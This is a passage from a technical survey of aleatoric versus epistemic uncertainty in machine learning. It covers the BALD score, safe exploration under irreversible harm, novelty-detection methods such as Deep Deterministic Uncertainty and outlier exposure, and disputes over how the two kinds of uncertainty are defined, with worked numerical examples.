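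The BALD score is the amount of uncertainty that more data will eventually remove, averaged over the possibilities the learner considers. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) shows that the score can be badly wrong about the amount that data will remove in the actual case. Before the first pull, for example, arm B has a total entropy of 1 bit and a BALD score of 0.279. If B in fact always pays, an agent that pulls it forever will become certain of the result, so the whole bit was reducible. Total entropy was then exactly right, and the BALD score was much too low. If B is instead a fair coin, none of the uncertainty was reducible, and the BALD score was the closer of the two.

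In simple models where exact Bayesian calculation is possible, Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the BALD score with the true long-run reduction in entropy after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. The score's errors could be large with little data but shrank as the data grew. The researchers then looked at active-learning experiments from earlier work, in which total entropy estimated the long-run reduction better than BALD did. Learners that used BALD still made more accurate predictions, which suggests that the better estimate did not lead to better choices of data.

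Their explanation is that BALD is a better estimate of how much the learner will learn about the model's parameters from the next observation than of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. For example, the first pull of B reduces the entropy over B's unknown probability of paying by 0.279 bits, exactly the BALD score, whether or not it pays and whatever the real probability is. Someone choosing the next few labels cares about this short-term gain, not about what infinite data would show. In the simple models, too, BALD was closer to the short-term gain than to the long-run reduction, though Bickford Smith and colleagues don't claim that this holds everywhere.

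This is mostly good news for exploration, since a score can rank the next experiments well even if it measures reducible uncertainty poorly. A safety rule that treats the same score as an absolute amount is less reliable. In the example where B always pays, a rule to stop investigating when the score is below 0.3 bits would end the investigation before the first pull, with one bit still to learn.

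### When exploration can do harm

A bad choice of photograph wastes a label, but a bad action can destroy the equipment or injure someone. The bandit's 1.083 depends on being able to return to arm A after a disappointing result. Suppose instead that a blank from B breaks the machine and ends the game. Starting with B is then worth only:

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.833

This is less than the 1.0 from pulling A twice, so the agent should leave B alone. Its epistemic uncertainty about B is still 0.279 bits, the same as in the game where it should try B first. The agent therefore also needs to know which mistakes it can undo.

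An agent driven only by curiosity has no reason to make this distinction. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that tells an agent its game has ended, because it can reveal too much about the intended goal. Dying was then like any other event, and the agent would avoid it only if it was boring. The agents still learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the familiar start of the game. This would not protect a robot that could break in a new way each time.

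Errors in the estimate also matter more here. If an ensemble agrees too early about a harmless room, the agent misses something it could have learned, while the same error about a staircase may lead to a fall. The noisy-television experiments test whether disagreement disappears when there is nothing left to learn, but not whether it is high enough before the first dangerous action.

### Optimism, pessimism and supervision

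The traditional approach to exploration is optimism. The agent considers a range of plausible values for each action and judges the action by the best of them. If the middle 90% of values for arm B count as plausible, an optimistic agent rates B at 0.95 and pulls it. If B gives low rewards, the range shifts down and the agent eventually returns to A. This works well as long as the agent survives the bad outcomes it meets while exploring.

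A pessimistic agent rates B at 0.05 and never pulls it, so it gets no new evidence and the rating never changes. This is the right result if B can break the machine, but if B is harmless, the agent may permanently miss out on a much better arm.

Most methods for safe exploration use pessimism to decide which actions are allowed and optimism or curiosity to choose among them. Suppose a warehouse robot must always be able to stop within one metre, and experience has shown that it can do so at 1 metre per second. Its models give different stopping distances for higher speeds. The worst plausible distance is 0.9 metres at 1.2 metres per second and 1.4 metres at 1.5 metres per second, so the robot may test the first speed but not the second. If the test goes well, the models that predicted long stopping distances are given less weight, and the worst plausible distance at 1.5 metres per second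 may fall below a metre, which would add that speed to the permitted set.

*ActSafe* (2024) gives this kind of method a formal guarantee. The agent seeks the greatest epistemic uncertainty it can reach without leaving a set of safe policies, and each round of learning can enlarge the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, the agent stays within its safety limit in every episode, including while it is still learning. It also ends up close to the best policy it can reach by expanding the set this way. That may not be the best policy overall, because a safe region can be surrounded by actions that look too dangerous to test.

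The guarantee depends on assumptions that are hard to check in a real system. As with the earlier worst-case rules, one of the plausible models must be right. A single test at a speed of 1.2 is informative about 1.5 only if stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. If the wheels suddenly lose grip at 1.3, the models may all agree on a wrong prediction. The robot also needs some behaviour that is safe from the start.

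Recent methods differ mainly in how much of the safe set they explore. Earlier algorithms typically enlarged this set first and then looked for the best policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) notes that the best policy may lie outside the initial set, and adds two bonuses to the ordinary reward, one for exploring within the set and one for expanding it, so that the agent can explore, expand the set and improve its policy at the same time. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a second, optimistic set that excludes only the policies that are unsafe under every plausible model. A robot has no reason to learn about a corridor if no policy in this larger set would use it to go faster. Limiting exploration to what matters for the task reduces the number of uncertain situations the robot has to enter.

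*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further towards optimism. A risk-averse agent may explore too little and settle for poor results, so the paper adds a separate policy for gathering data, which uses optimistic estimates of both reward and harm. This may help the agent find better behaviour, but it reverses the protection described above, because uncertainty about an action's harm now makes the agent more willing to try it. The method makes more sense in a simulator than on a hospital ward, where exploration could harm real patients.

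Supervision resolves the conflict by letting someone else try risky actions first, as the mentor does in Cohen and Hutter's design. The agent then learns nothing about risky actions that the mentor never takes. If the mentor knows as little as the agent, the mentor is just as likely to cause an accident. In that case, a simulation or small-scale trial is more useful than a human opinion, if it resembles the real situation closely enough.

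### Known noise and risk-averse agents

Aleatoric uncertainty gives an agent no reason to explore, but it can still cause harm, as the old drug did. A *risk-averse* agent, which gives up some average reward for a more predictable result, will try to avoid known noise as well.

According to Mavor-Parker et al., Depeweg et al. and Clements et al. (2019) both separated the two kinds of uncertainty so that an agent could be rewarded for exploring and punished for exposure to noise. The following example does this with variances. Arm D always pays 0.5, and A and B are the arms from the original bandit. The "exploring" score is the average payout plus three times the epistemic variance (an arbitrary weight), minus the aleatoric variance. The "cautious" score subtracts both variances.

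| Arm | Average payout | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Exploring score | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.083 |

The exploring agent chooses B and the cautious one chooses D. A is never the best choice, because its noise is undesirable and the agent can't learn anything from it. B drops from first to last when mistakes become irreversible, although its payouts have not changed. An agent that knew only the total variance, 0.25 for both A and B, would have to score them equally in either situation.

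## Novelty detection: telling the unfamiliar from the ambiguous

A monitor that measures only total uncertainty has the same problem as that agent. It is meant to flag inputs unlike the training data, so that a human can step in before anyone relies on the system's answer. A threshold on total uncertainty will produce false alarms for blurred photos of dogs and miss cats that a dog-breed classifier labels with confidence. The usual proposal is to flag inputs with high ensemble disagreement or few training examples nearby instead.

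Detecting novelty this way works only if unfamiliar inputs produce disagreement or low density. That assumption is much less well supported than the criticism of total uncertainty.

### The four cases

An input can be familiar or novel, and the classifier's prediction can be clear or ambiguous. For a website that names dog breeds, this gives four cases:

| Photograph | Prediction | Total uncertainty | What a novelty score should be | Right response |
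|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture of a beagle | Confident | Low | Low | Name the breed |
| Blurred dog, either a beagle or a foxhound | Split | High | Low | Name both breeds |
| Cat that the network takes for a Pomeranian | Confident | Low | High | Raise the alarm |
| Cat that the network can't place | Split | High | High | Raise the alarm |

For the cats, "confident" and "split" describe only the network's output. As Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for novel inputs, because the training data give no probabilities for a cat's breed.

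A separate novelty score helps more when ambiguous inputs are common. Suppose users upload 9,000 clear photographs of dogs, 900 ambiguous ones and 100 photographs of cats, and the network is confident about 60 of the cats. A monitor that flags every split prediction would raise 940 alarms, 40 of them for cats. With 10 ambiguous dogs instead of 900, it would raise 50 alarms, 40 of them for cats. In both cases, it would miss the 60 cats the network is confident about.

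Mukhoti and colleagues point out that standard, curated image collections contain few ambiguous images, so total uncertainty detects novelty well on them, sometimes better than mutual information does. Of ten papers they list on the subject, only two tried mutual information.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, studied ImageNet, a large collection in which many photographs show more than one kind of object. Networks trained on ImageNet were more uncertain about these photographs than about the rest. The researchers tested how well novelty scores separated these multi-object photographs from photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. They used *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Scores based on total uncertainty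 reached only about 60%.

Confident mistakes are common too. Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and found that, on average across 14 networks, it also accepted 66.5% of novel ones. In a simpler experiment, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

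Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses one network to sort inputs into clear, ambiguous and novel:

1. Train a classifier with two constraints on its layers. *Residual connections* add a layer's input to its output, which keeps the network sensitive to differences between images. *Spectral normalisation* limits how far a layer can stretch distances, which stops the network from overreacting to small differences.
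2. Run the training images through the finished network and record their features. For each class, calculate the mean and covariance of the features and the class's share of the images. These define one Gaussian distribution per class.
3. For a new image, add up the densities of these Gaussians at its features, weighted by each class's share. If the total is below a threshold, flag the image as novel and ignore the predicted class. The threshold can come from the training images, for example the density that 99% of them exceed.
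4. If the density is high enough, calculate the entropy of the softmax output. High entropy means the image is ambiguous, and low entropy means it is clear.

Suppose images have a single feature. Beagles cluster around −2 and foxhounds around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two breeds are equally common. The log-odds that a dog is a foxhound are then four times the feature value, so the classifier becomes more confident the further an image lies from the midpoint:

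| Feature value | Chance of foxhound | Entropy in bits | Density | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.004 | 0.200 | Clear foxhound |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.054 | Ambiguous |
| 8 | Practically 100% | Practically 0 | 0.000000003 | Novel |

A density threshold of about 0.013 accepts 99% of these dogs. It also accepts the ambiguous dog but rejects the last image, which is the least like the training data even though the classifier is most confident about it.

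A single network's entropy can even be lower for an unfamiliar input than for an ambiguous one, which is the wrong order for detecting novelty. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a blurred dog a 50% chance of being a foxhound. For a cat, half the members say 90% and half say 10%. The average forecast is 50% in both cases, but each member's entropy is 1 bit for the dog and only 0.469 bits for the cat. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that if two inputs have equal total uncertainty but an ensemble disagrees more about one of them, at least one member will have lower entropy for that input.

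To test DDU, they used a generative model to blend pairs of handwritten digits into images with several plausible labels, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary digits. Small pictures of clothing served as the novel images. They trained three networks on the digits and measured how well each score picked out the clothing:

| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
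|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 84.23% | 71.41% |
| VGG-16 | 84.04% | 89.01% |
| ResNet-18 with DDU's constraints | 83.01% | 99.91% |

Entropy often failed to distinguish clothing from ambiguous digits, regardless of the network. Density separated them almost perfectly in the constrained network but did worse than entropy in LeNet. The researchers attribute such failures to *feature collapse*, in which a network gives novel images the same features as familiar ones.

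The test was fairly easy because clothing looks nothing like a digit. The ambiguous digits were also unlikely to look novel, since the researchers had used an ensemble's mutual information to filter out junk images. They also trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of novel photographs. With a ResNet-50, DDU's feature density reached an AUROC of 59%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The mutual information of three networks reached 55%, and softmax entropy reached 51%.

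### Unfamiliar inputs without disagreement

Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks detect novelty only if the hypotheses that fit the training data make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give a simple example in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. A learner considers just two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Once the training data show which one is right, the learner has no epistemic uncertainty about any input, even one unlike anything in the data.

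For example, suppose a learner knows that a spring stretches by either 2 or 3 centimetres per kilogram. One accurate measurement with a 1-kilogram weight shows which is correct. The learner is then certain how far the spring will stretch under 1,000 kilograms, although that weight would snap it.

Other priors do produce the disagreement that a monitor needs. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions that specifies how strongly the function's values at different inputs are correlated. One common choice makes the correlation exp(−r²/2) for inputs a distance r apart. If the variance starts at 1 and the learner observes the function exactly at one input, the variance left at distance r is:

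1 − exp(−r²)

This is 0 at the observed input, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. The learner's uncertainty grows away from the data because its prior treats distant inputs as almost unrelated, whereas the spring learner's prior treats them as completely related.

A neural network's prior depends on its architecture and the prior for its weights. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian calculation is possible. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data, and finite networks behaved similarly. A better approximation to the posterior would therefore not fix the problem on its own. They also argue that good generalisation and high uncertainty on novel inputs partly conflict, because prior knowledge that lets a network extend a pattern also makes it confident where the pattern may not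 hold.

Ordinary ensembles can fail in the same way. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. The ensemble was uncertain only along the boundary between the crescents and stayed confident far from both, probably because the problem was so simple that the ensemble's members all generalised alike. Rudner and Toner (2024) warn in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that there is no way to verify that an ensemble's members will disagree about any given unfamiliar input.

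Collecting more ordinary data can make novelty detection worse, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks while novel inputs keep arriving. Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a network to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using an approximate posterior for that layer's weights. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and novelty detection fell towards the level of a network with a single setting of its weights.

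That experiment kept the features fixed, which limited the hypotheses available. If the model class contained functions that make the same predictions for every dog but different predictions for cats, uncertainty about a cat could persist after training on any number of dogs. Even then, the functions would differ on which breed to assign, which is only an indirect sign that the animal isn't a dog.

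### Unfamiliar inputs with high density

Density looks like a more direct signal, since "unfamiliar" almost means "unlike most of the training data". Some *generative models*, which learn the distribution of the inputs themselves, can calculate exactly how much probability density they assign to an image. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested one called Glow on images from collections it had not trained on. They reported densities in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density:

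| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The model gave the unfamiliar images higher densities in both tests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension means that house numbers typically got a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as animals and vehicles. A monitor that flagged low density would stop the familiar photographs and let the house numbers through. Two other types of generative model also gave the unfamiliar images higher densities. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

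Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap partly by the averages and variances of the two collections. A point can have high density and still be unfamiliar. For example, in a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, almost every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but samples almost never land near it because the region around it has so little volume.

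One reply is to test for *typicality* by flagging inputs with unusually high density as well as those with low density. For the Gaussian, this means checking that an input is about 55 from the centre. Li and colleagues object that one could just as well check that the coordinates average close to 0, as they do for almost every sample. The centre fails the first check and passes the second, while a point whose coordinates all equal 1 does the opposite, so someone still has to decide which properties matter.

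They also argue that density is the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is novel are proportional to:

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar)

A model of the training data estimates only the denominator of the ratio between the novel and familiar densities. In one example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and novel ones a Gaussian with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging low density under the correct model of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives 92.1%, because low density under that model means a large input value. If the novel inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 7.9%, so the best detector depends on how the novel inputs are distributed.

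Novelty detection also depends on what the user counts as novel. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundredth as common as each cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies therefore rates every dog as far more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help a user who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats.

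Measuring density in feature space, as DDU does, discards some irrelevant detail but can also discard useful information. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would pick out dogs. The AUROC was 54%, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. For networks trained on ImageNet, even a linear detector given examples of the novel images could not fully separate them from familiar ones.

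Where the features contained the right information, the distance often gave too much weight to irrelevant directions. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the novel images, and the best directions for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse. These networks lacked DDU's spectral normalisation. It might have reduced the overlap, but the weak results on ImageNet-O suggest that some would have remained.

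### Training on examples of novelty

If the best detector depends on the novelty, developers can try showing it some. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed this under the name *outlier exposure* in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). A classifier trains on its ordinary data and on a separate set of outliers, and minimises:

loss on ordinary data + λ × loss on outliers

The outlier loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. With two classes, it is 1 bit for a 50–50 forecast and 3.33 bits for a 99–1 forecast, so the network learns not to be confident about outliers. The setting λ controls how much this loss counts in training. According to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, what the network learns also works on kinds of outlier it has not seen. Developers have to find the outliers first, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set,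 and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions scraping, curating and downloading them.

Outlier exposure helps when the network mistakes a cat for a Pomeranian, but it doesn't necessarily prevent false alarms. With only two breeds, the ideal output for a cat is 50–50, the same as for a blurred dog that could be either breed. With ten breeds, the outputs can differ, because equal probabilities across all ten have an entropy of 3.32 bits, while an even split between two has an entropy of 1 bit.

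Li and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using a varied set of photographs as outliers. The method improved detection on most collections of novel images but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from natural photographs. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on images of the familiar classes that had been altered or came from a different source. A network trained to give uncertain predictions on unusual images may fail to classify a noisy picture of a dog that it could otherwise have recognised. For many uses, Li and colleagues prefer a system that copes with such changes to one that flags them.

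A more direct approach is to add a class for "anything else". In another of their experiments, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, since they are more like porcupines than cups. The network had learned what cups and skyscrapers look like rather than how to recognise unfamiliar things in general.

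Rudner and Toner consider it a basic obstacle that developers rarely have data covering everything "none of the above" could mean. In their example, a medical classifier that has learned to give uncertain predictions on commonly known kinds of image corruption may still fail in a hospital with different equipment. When the real novelty differs from the training outliers, the monitor's training gives it no basis for raising an alarm, and its good results on known outliers may make operators trust it too much.

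Training on broader data helps more generally, because a network trained on many kinds of object learns more of the features that distinguish them. Li and colleagues found that larger networks with more varied training usually detected novelty better. But some of the gain may come from the test images no longer being novel. Detection jumped for networks whose earlier training had included the collection that supplied the "unfamiliar" images. Even the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, could not distinguish all the novel images in the hardest test by their features.

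### Distributional uncertainty

Some researchers treat unfamiliarity as a third kind of uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), Malinin and Gales distinguish data uncertainty, which is aleatoric, from model uncertainty, which concerns the network's parameters. They add *distributional uncertainty*, which arises when an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They object that Bayesian methods represent this third kind only indirectly, as part of model uncertainty. They want to separate the three because each calls for a different action. In active learning, for example, distributional uncertainty is a reason to collect training data of the new kind.

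Prior networks represent distributional uncertainty by the spread of their Dirichlet distribution. The network might output (100, 100) for a dog that could equally be either of two breeds, and the much more spread-out (1, 1) for a cat. This solves the two-breed problem that outlier exposure has. It also avoids the difficulty with growing datasets, since a network can output (1, 1) for a cat even when there is no uncertainty about its parameters.

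The network has to learn when to do this, however, and *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) explains that the training objective and the training data determine how the second-order distribution behaves. Distributional uncertainty therefore describes more clearly what the monitor should measure, but estimating it this way still depends on the right training examples.

Researchers could also classify uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs as either epistemic or aleatoric. The blog post *Distributional Uncertainty* argues that the right choice depends on which answers the model can give. A classifier that can only name dog breeds will mislabel a photograph of a cat however much it is trained, so on this view its uncertainty is irreducible and counts as aleatoric. If the developer adds an "undefined" class and suitable training images, the classifier can learn to avoid the mistake, and the uncertainty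 becomes epistemic. The photograph is the same in both cases and need not contain any noise. Calling the uncertainty aleatoric therefore makes sense only if the word covers everything a particular model cannot learn, which is a much broader category than noise in the outcome.

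## Whether the definitions are consistent

In several cases, including the cat photograph, researchers agree about what a system doesn't know but disagree about whether to call its uncertainty epistemic or aleatoric. Some of these disagreements are only about words, but others affect whether a system asks a question, runs an experiment or raises an alarm.

### Labels that depend on the modeller

A coin toss looks random to someone watching it, but a machine that measured the coin's speed and spin precisely enough could predict how it would land. Whether the uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on which measurements the forecaster can make. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, written for engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Two engineers studying the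 same bridge can therefore label the same uncertainty differently without either making a mistake.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The chatbot has learned all the release dates and assigns equal probability to two countries with different dates, so it has one bit of uncertainty about the right answer. More training on release dates would not help, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the user's answer to a follow-up question about the country would remove the whole bit. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Min and others that found ambiguities like this in 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries.

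When a chatbot reduces its uncertainty by asking the user a question, one could still call that uncertainty aleatoric, because the model's input is the conversation so far, and the reply creates a new input with less noise without changing the noise at the old one. One could equally call it epistemic, because the chatbot was able to reduce it by asking. Adding a column to a table of patient records changes the kind of input the model takes, which can explain a change in the uncertainty. That explanation is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose input is a string of text both before and after the reply. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view, the uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking, then aleatoric, and epistemic again if the chatbot finds another question to ask.

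The deferral rule "ask when the uncertainty is epistemic" is circular if "epistemic" means "the modeller sees a way to reduce it". The rule then means "ask when you think asking could help", and the chatbot still has to work out whether it could. It can do this directly by calculating the value of information, without classifying the uncertainty. Guessing the country gives the right date half the time, while asking gives it every time if the user knows which country they mean, so asking raises the chance of a right answer by 0.5.

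The labels depend on the modeller but are not arbitrary, because once someone has listed the available questions, measurements and experiments, it is a matter of fact whether one of them would reduce the uncertainty. A 2012 report on reactor safety by PNNL, an American national laboratory, mentions a view among risk analysts that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it doesn't affect what a study contributes to a decision. In this sense, the chatbot's label is harmless if the designers compare the options directly, but it does damage if they program the chatbot to ask only when an estimate called "epistemic" is high, because the usual estimates would count the uncertainty about the missing country as noise.

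Exploration requires the same list of options. A robot that can only watch a coin has nothing to learn from a thousandth toss, but it may have a lot to learn if it can fit a faster camera. This objection applies less to novelty detection, which compares an input with existing training data, because that comparison doesn't depend on what the modeller plans to do next.

### Disagreement, ignorance and distance

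Researchers measure epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways, even for the same learner and the same options. Kirchhof and colleagues use a case identical to the trick coin, in which a learner has ruled out every probability of heads except 0 and 1 and considers those two equally likely. They ask whether the learner's epistemic uncertainty is now at its maximum or its minimum.

Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement would choose "high", because the two remaining hypotheses contradict each other completely and mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit. Others define it by how many hypotheses remain plausible. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), for example, treats it as higher when the posterior is less concentrated. By that standard, a learner that started with every probability between 0 and 1 and narrowed them down to two has learned a great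 deal. A third group measures it by how much training data lies near the input, as in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. The two remaining hypotheses alone don't determine that amount.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, whereas "epistemic uncertainty" ought to mean ignorance. They list properties that a good measure should have. Three of them matter most here:

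- Epistemic uncertainty is highest when the learner treats every probability as equally likely.
- It does not fall when the learner's weight spreads outward around the same average.
- It stays the same when all the hypotheses shift by the same amount.

Mutual information lacks the first property. It is 0.279 bits for a learner that treats every bias of a coin as equally likely, but 1 bit for the trick coin. Wimmer and colleagues find this implausible, since the learner in the trick-coin case "undoubtedly knows more than nothing". Mutual information also lacks the third property. For two equally weighted hypotheses in which the chance of heads is 0.4 and 0.6, mutual information is 0.029 bits. Raising both chances by 0.4, to 0.8 and 1, increases it to 0.108 bits, although the chances are no further apart.

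These properties imply that the trick coin has as much epistemic uncertainty as the unknown bias. Kirchhof and colleagues instead conclude from them that it must have almost none, which doesn't follow. Suppose a learner treats every bias as equally likely, and each hypothesis is replaced with a pair at the extremes that has the same average. For example, the hypothesis that heads has a probability of 0.7 becomes 70% weight on a probability of 1 and 30% on a probability of 0. Doing this for every hypothesis produces the trick coin, with half the weight at each end. Because the weight has only spread outward, the second property implies that the trick coin has at least as much epistemic uncertainty as the unknown bias. By the first property it can't have more, so the two are equal. Wimmer and colleagues also give a strict version of the second property, in which spreading must increase epistemic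 uncertainty. No measure can satisfy both that version and the first property.

They add that mutual information also lacks the second property, but the two beliefs in their example have different averages, 0.7 and 0.5. Spreading the weight outward without changing the average cannot lower mutual information, because it leaves the entropy of the average forecast unchanged and can only lower the average entropy of the hypotheses.

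Disagreement is the better guide for deferral. The following table compares mutual information with how much the chance of a wrong guess falls, on average, when someone tells the learner the true probability of heads:

| What the learner thinks the chance of heads could be | Mutual information | Fall in the chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.531 bits | 0.4 |
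| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.279 bits | 0.25 |

The learner with the most hypotheses gains the least from being told which one is true. A robot that ranked its questions by the number of plausible hypotheses would therefore ask first about the coin where the answer helps least.

The number of hypotheses is more useful for planning a long series of experiments. One toss is enough to learn everything about the trick coin, while measuring an unknown bias to within a few percentage points takes hundreds. An exploring agent might therefore use disagreement to choose its next action and the concentration of its posterior to judge how much work remains. But it could still waste time trying to distinguish between settings of a network's weights that make identical predictions.

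Novelty detection depends on how closely an input resembles the training data, which neither disagreement nor posterior concentration measures. The three definitions are compatible if each is used for its own purpose. They conflict when a designer chooses a measure for one purpose and then relies on it for another because the uncertainty relevant to each is called "epistemic".

### Uncertainty about the amount of noise

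Wimmer and colleagues also object to the assumption that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty add up to total uncertainty. A learner that knows nothing about a coin's bias has one bit of total uncertainty about the next toss. If its epistemic uncertainty should also be at its maximum of one bit, subtracting it from the total leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty. But if the coin is fair, the toss has one bit of aleatoric uncertainty. They conclude that the difference between ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would be at most a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

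The standard decomposition avoids this result by giving the ignorant learner 0.721 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. But this is an average over the biases the learner considers possible, and the true figure could be anything from 0 to 1. The estimate therefore depends on what the learner doesn't know. Engineers face the same problem. Li explains in *Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that they treat the wind on a building as random but estimate how strong it gets from historical records, so their model of the randomness is uncertain too.

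This is one reason a curious agent that subtracts expected noise can stop exploring an unfamiliar place too early. A learner that defers to humans has the opposite problem when it underestimates noise. It asks too often because it treats questions that nobody can answer as ones a human could.

### A straight line through curved data

The definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too, most clearly when the model is too simple. Suppose a learner can fit only straight lines, and the outcome is exactly the square of the input, with no noise. The inputs −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, so the outcomes are 1, 0 and 1. The best line is flat, at a height of 2/3. It is wrong by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which makes the average squared error:

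(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) / 3 = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

The error stays at 0.22 however many points the learner sees. With enough data, the plausible lines are almost identical, so there is almost no disagreement between them. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the chosen class still makes with unlimited data, and they would count the whole 0.22 as aleatoric. Others reserve the term for variation in the outcome at a given input. There is none here, so they would call the error epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a richer model class can also reduce uncertainty. In this example, a learner that can fit a parabola would remove the error with three points.

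The choice also determines the epistemic part for anyone who defines it as the total minus the aleatoric part. Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the two-way scheme for having no separate category for this error, which statisticians call *model bias*. A third category would end the disagreement over how to label the error. It would also be more useful to developers, who might give up on reducing the error if it is called "irreducible", or collect data that will never help if it is called "reducible with more data".

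Model bias is a serious problem for deferral based on disagreement. A human who recognises the curve could correct every prediction, but the learner's hypotheses all agree, so it never defers. Learning to defer would do better on familiar inputs, because records of past cases would show that the human is right where the line is wrong. An agent that explores by disagreement would stop exploring the curve, and an agent that explores by prediction error would keep exploring it indefinitely without learning anything. Neither would detect that it needs a different kind of model.

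The effect on novelty detection is worse. At an input of 3, far from the training data, the line still predicts 2/3, while the true outcome is 9. All the plausible lines agree on this prediction, and the estimated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.47, so the forecast gives no sign that it is off by more than 8. A detector that measured distance from the training inputs would at least flag 3 as unusual.

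*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that researchers use "aleatoric" for four quantities that can all differ: the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the evaluation data, the model's average entropy, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited training. Suppose crowd workers label the training photographs as one of two breeds and get 10% wrong at random, while experts label the test photographs perfectly. The training labels then have 0.469 bits of noise per photograph, and the test labels have none. A model that exactly learns the distribution of the crowd's labels will assign 90% probability to the correct breed, even for photographs that experts always label correctly.

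### Data that never reduce epistemic uncertainty

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that researchers often use a definition and a measure of epistemic uncertainty that contradict each other. They define it as the part of uncertainty that more training data removes, but measure it as mutual information. Kendall and Gal, for example, give this kind of definition when they describe it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data".

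Young's example has two regions of inputs and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from region 0, where every label is the result of a fair coin toss. In region 1 every label equals the hidden bit, and the learner has to predict a label there. The two coins make the same point. The learner may watch the fair coin as often as it likes, and must then predict the trick coin, whose face is the hidden bit. The proof takes four steps:

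1. The fair coin's tosses don't depend on the trick coin's face. Any particular sequence of n tosses has probability (½)ⁿ whether the trick coin is two-headed or two-tailed.
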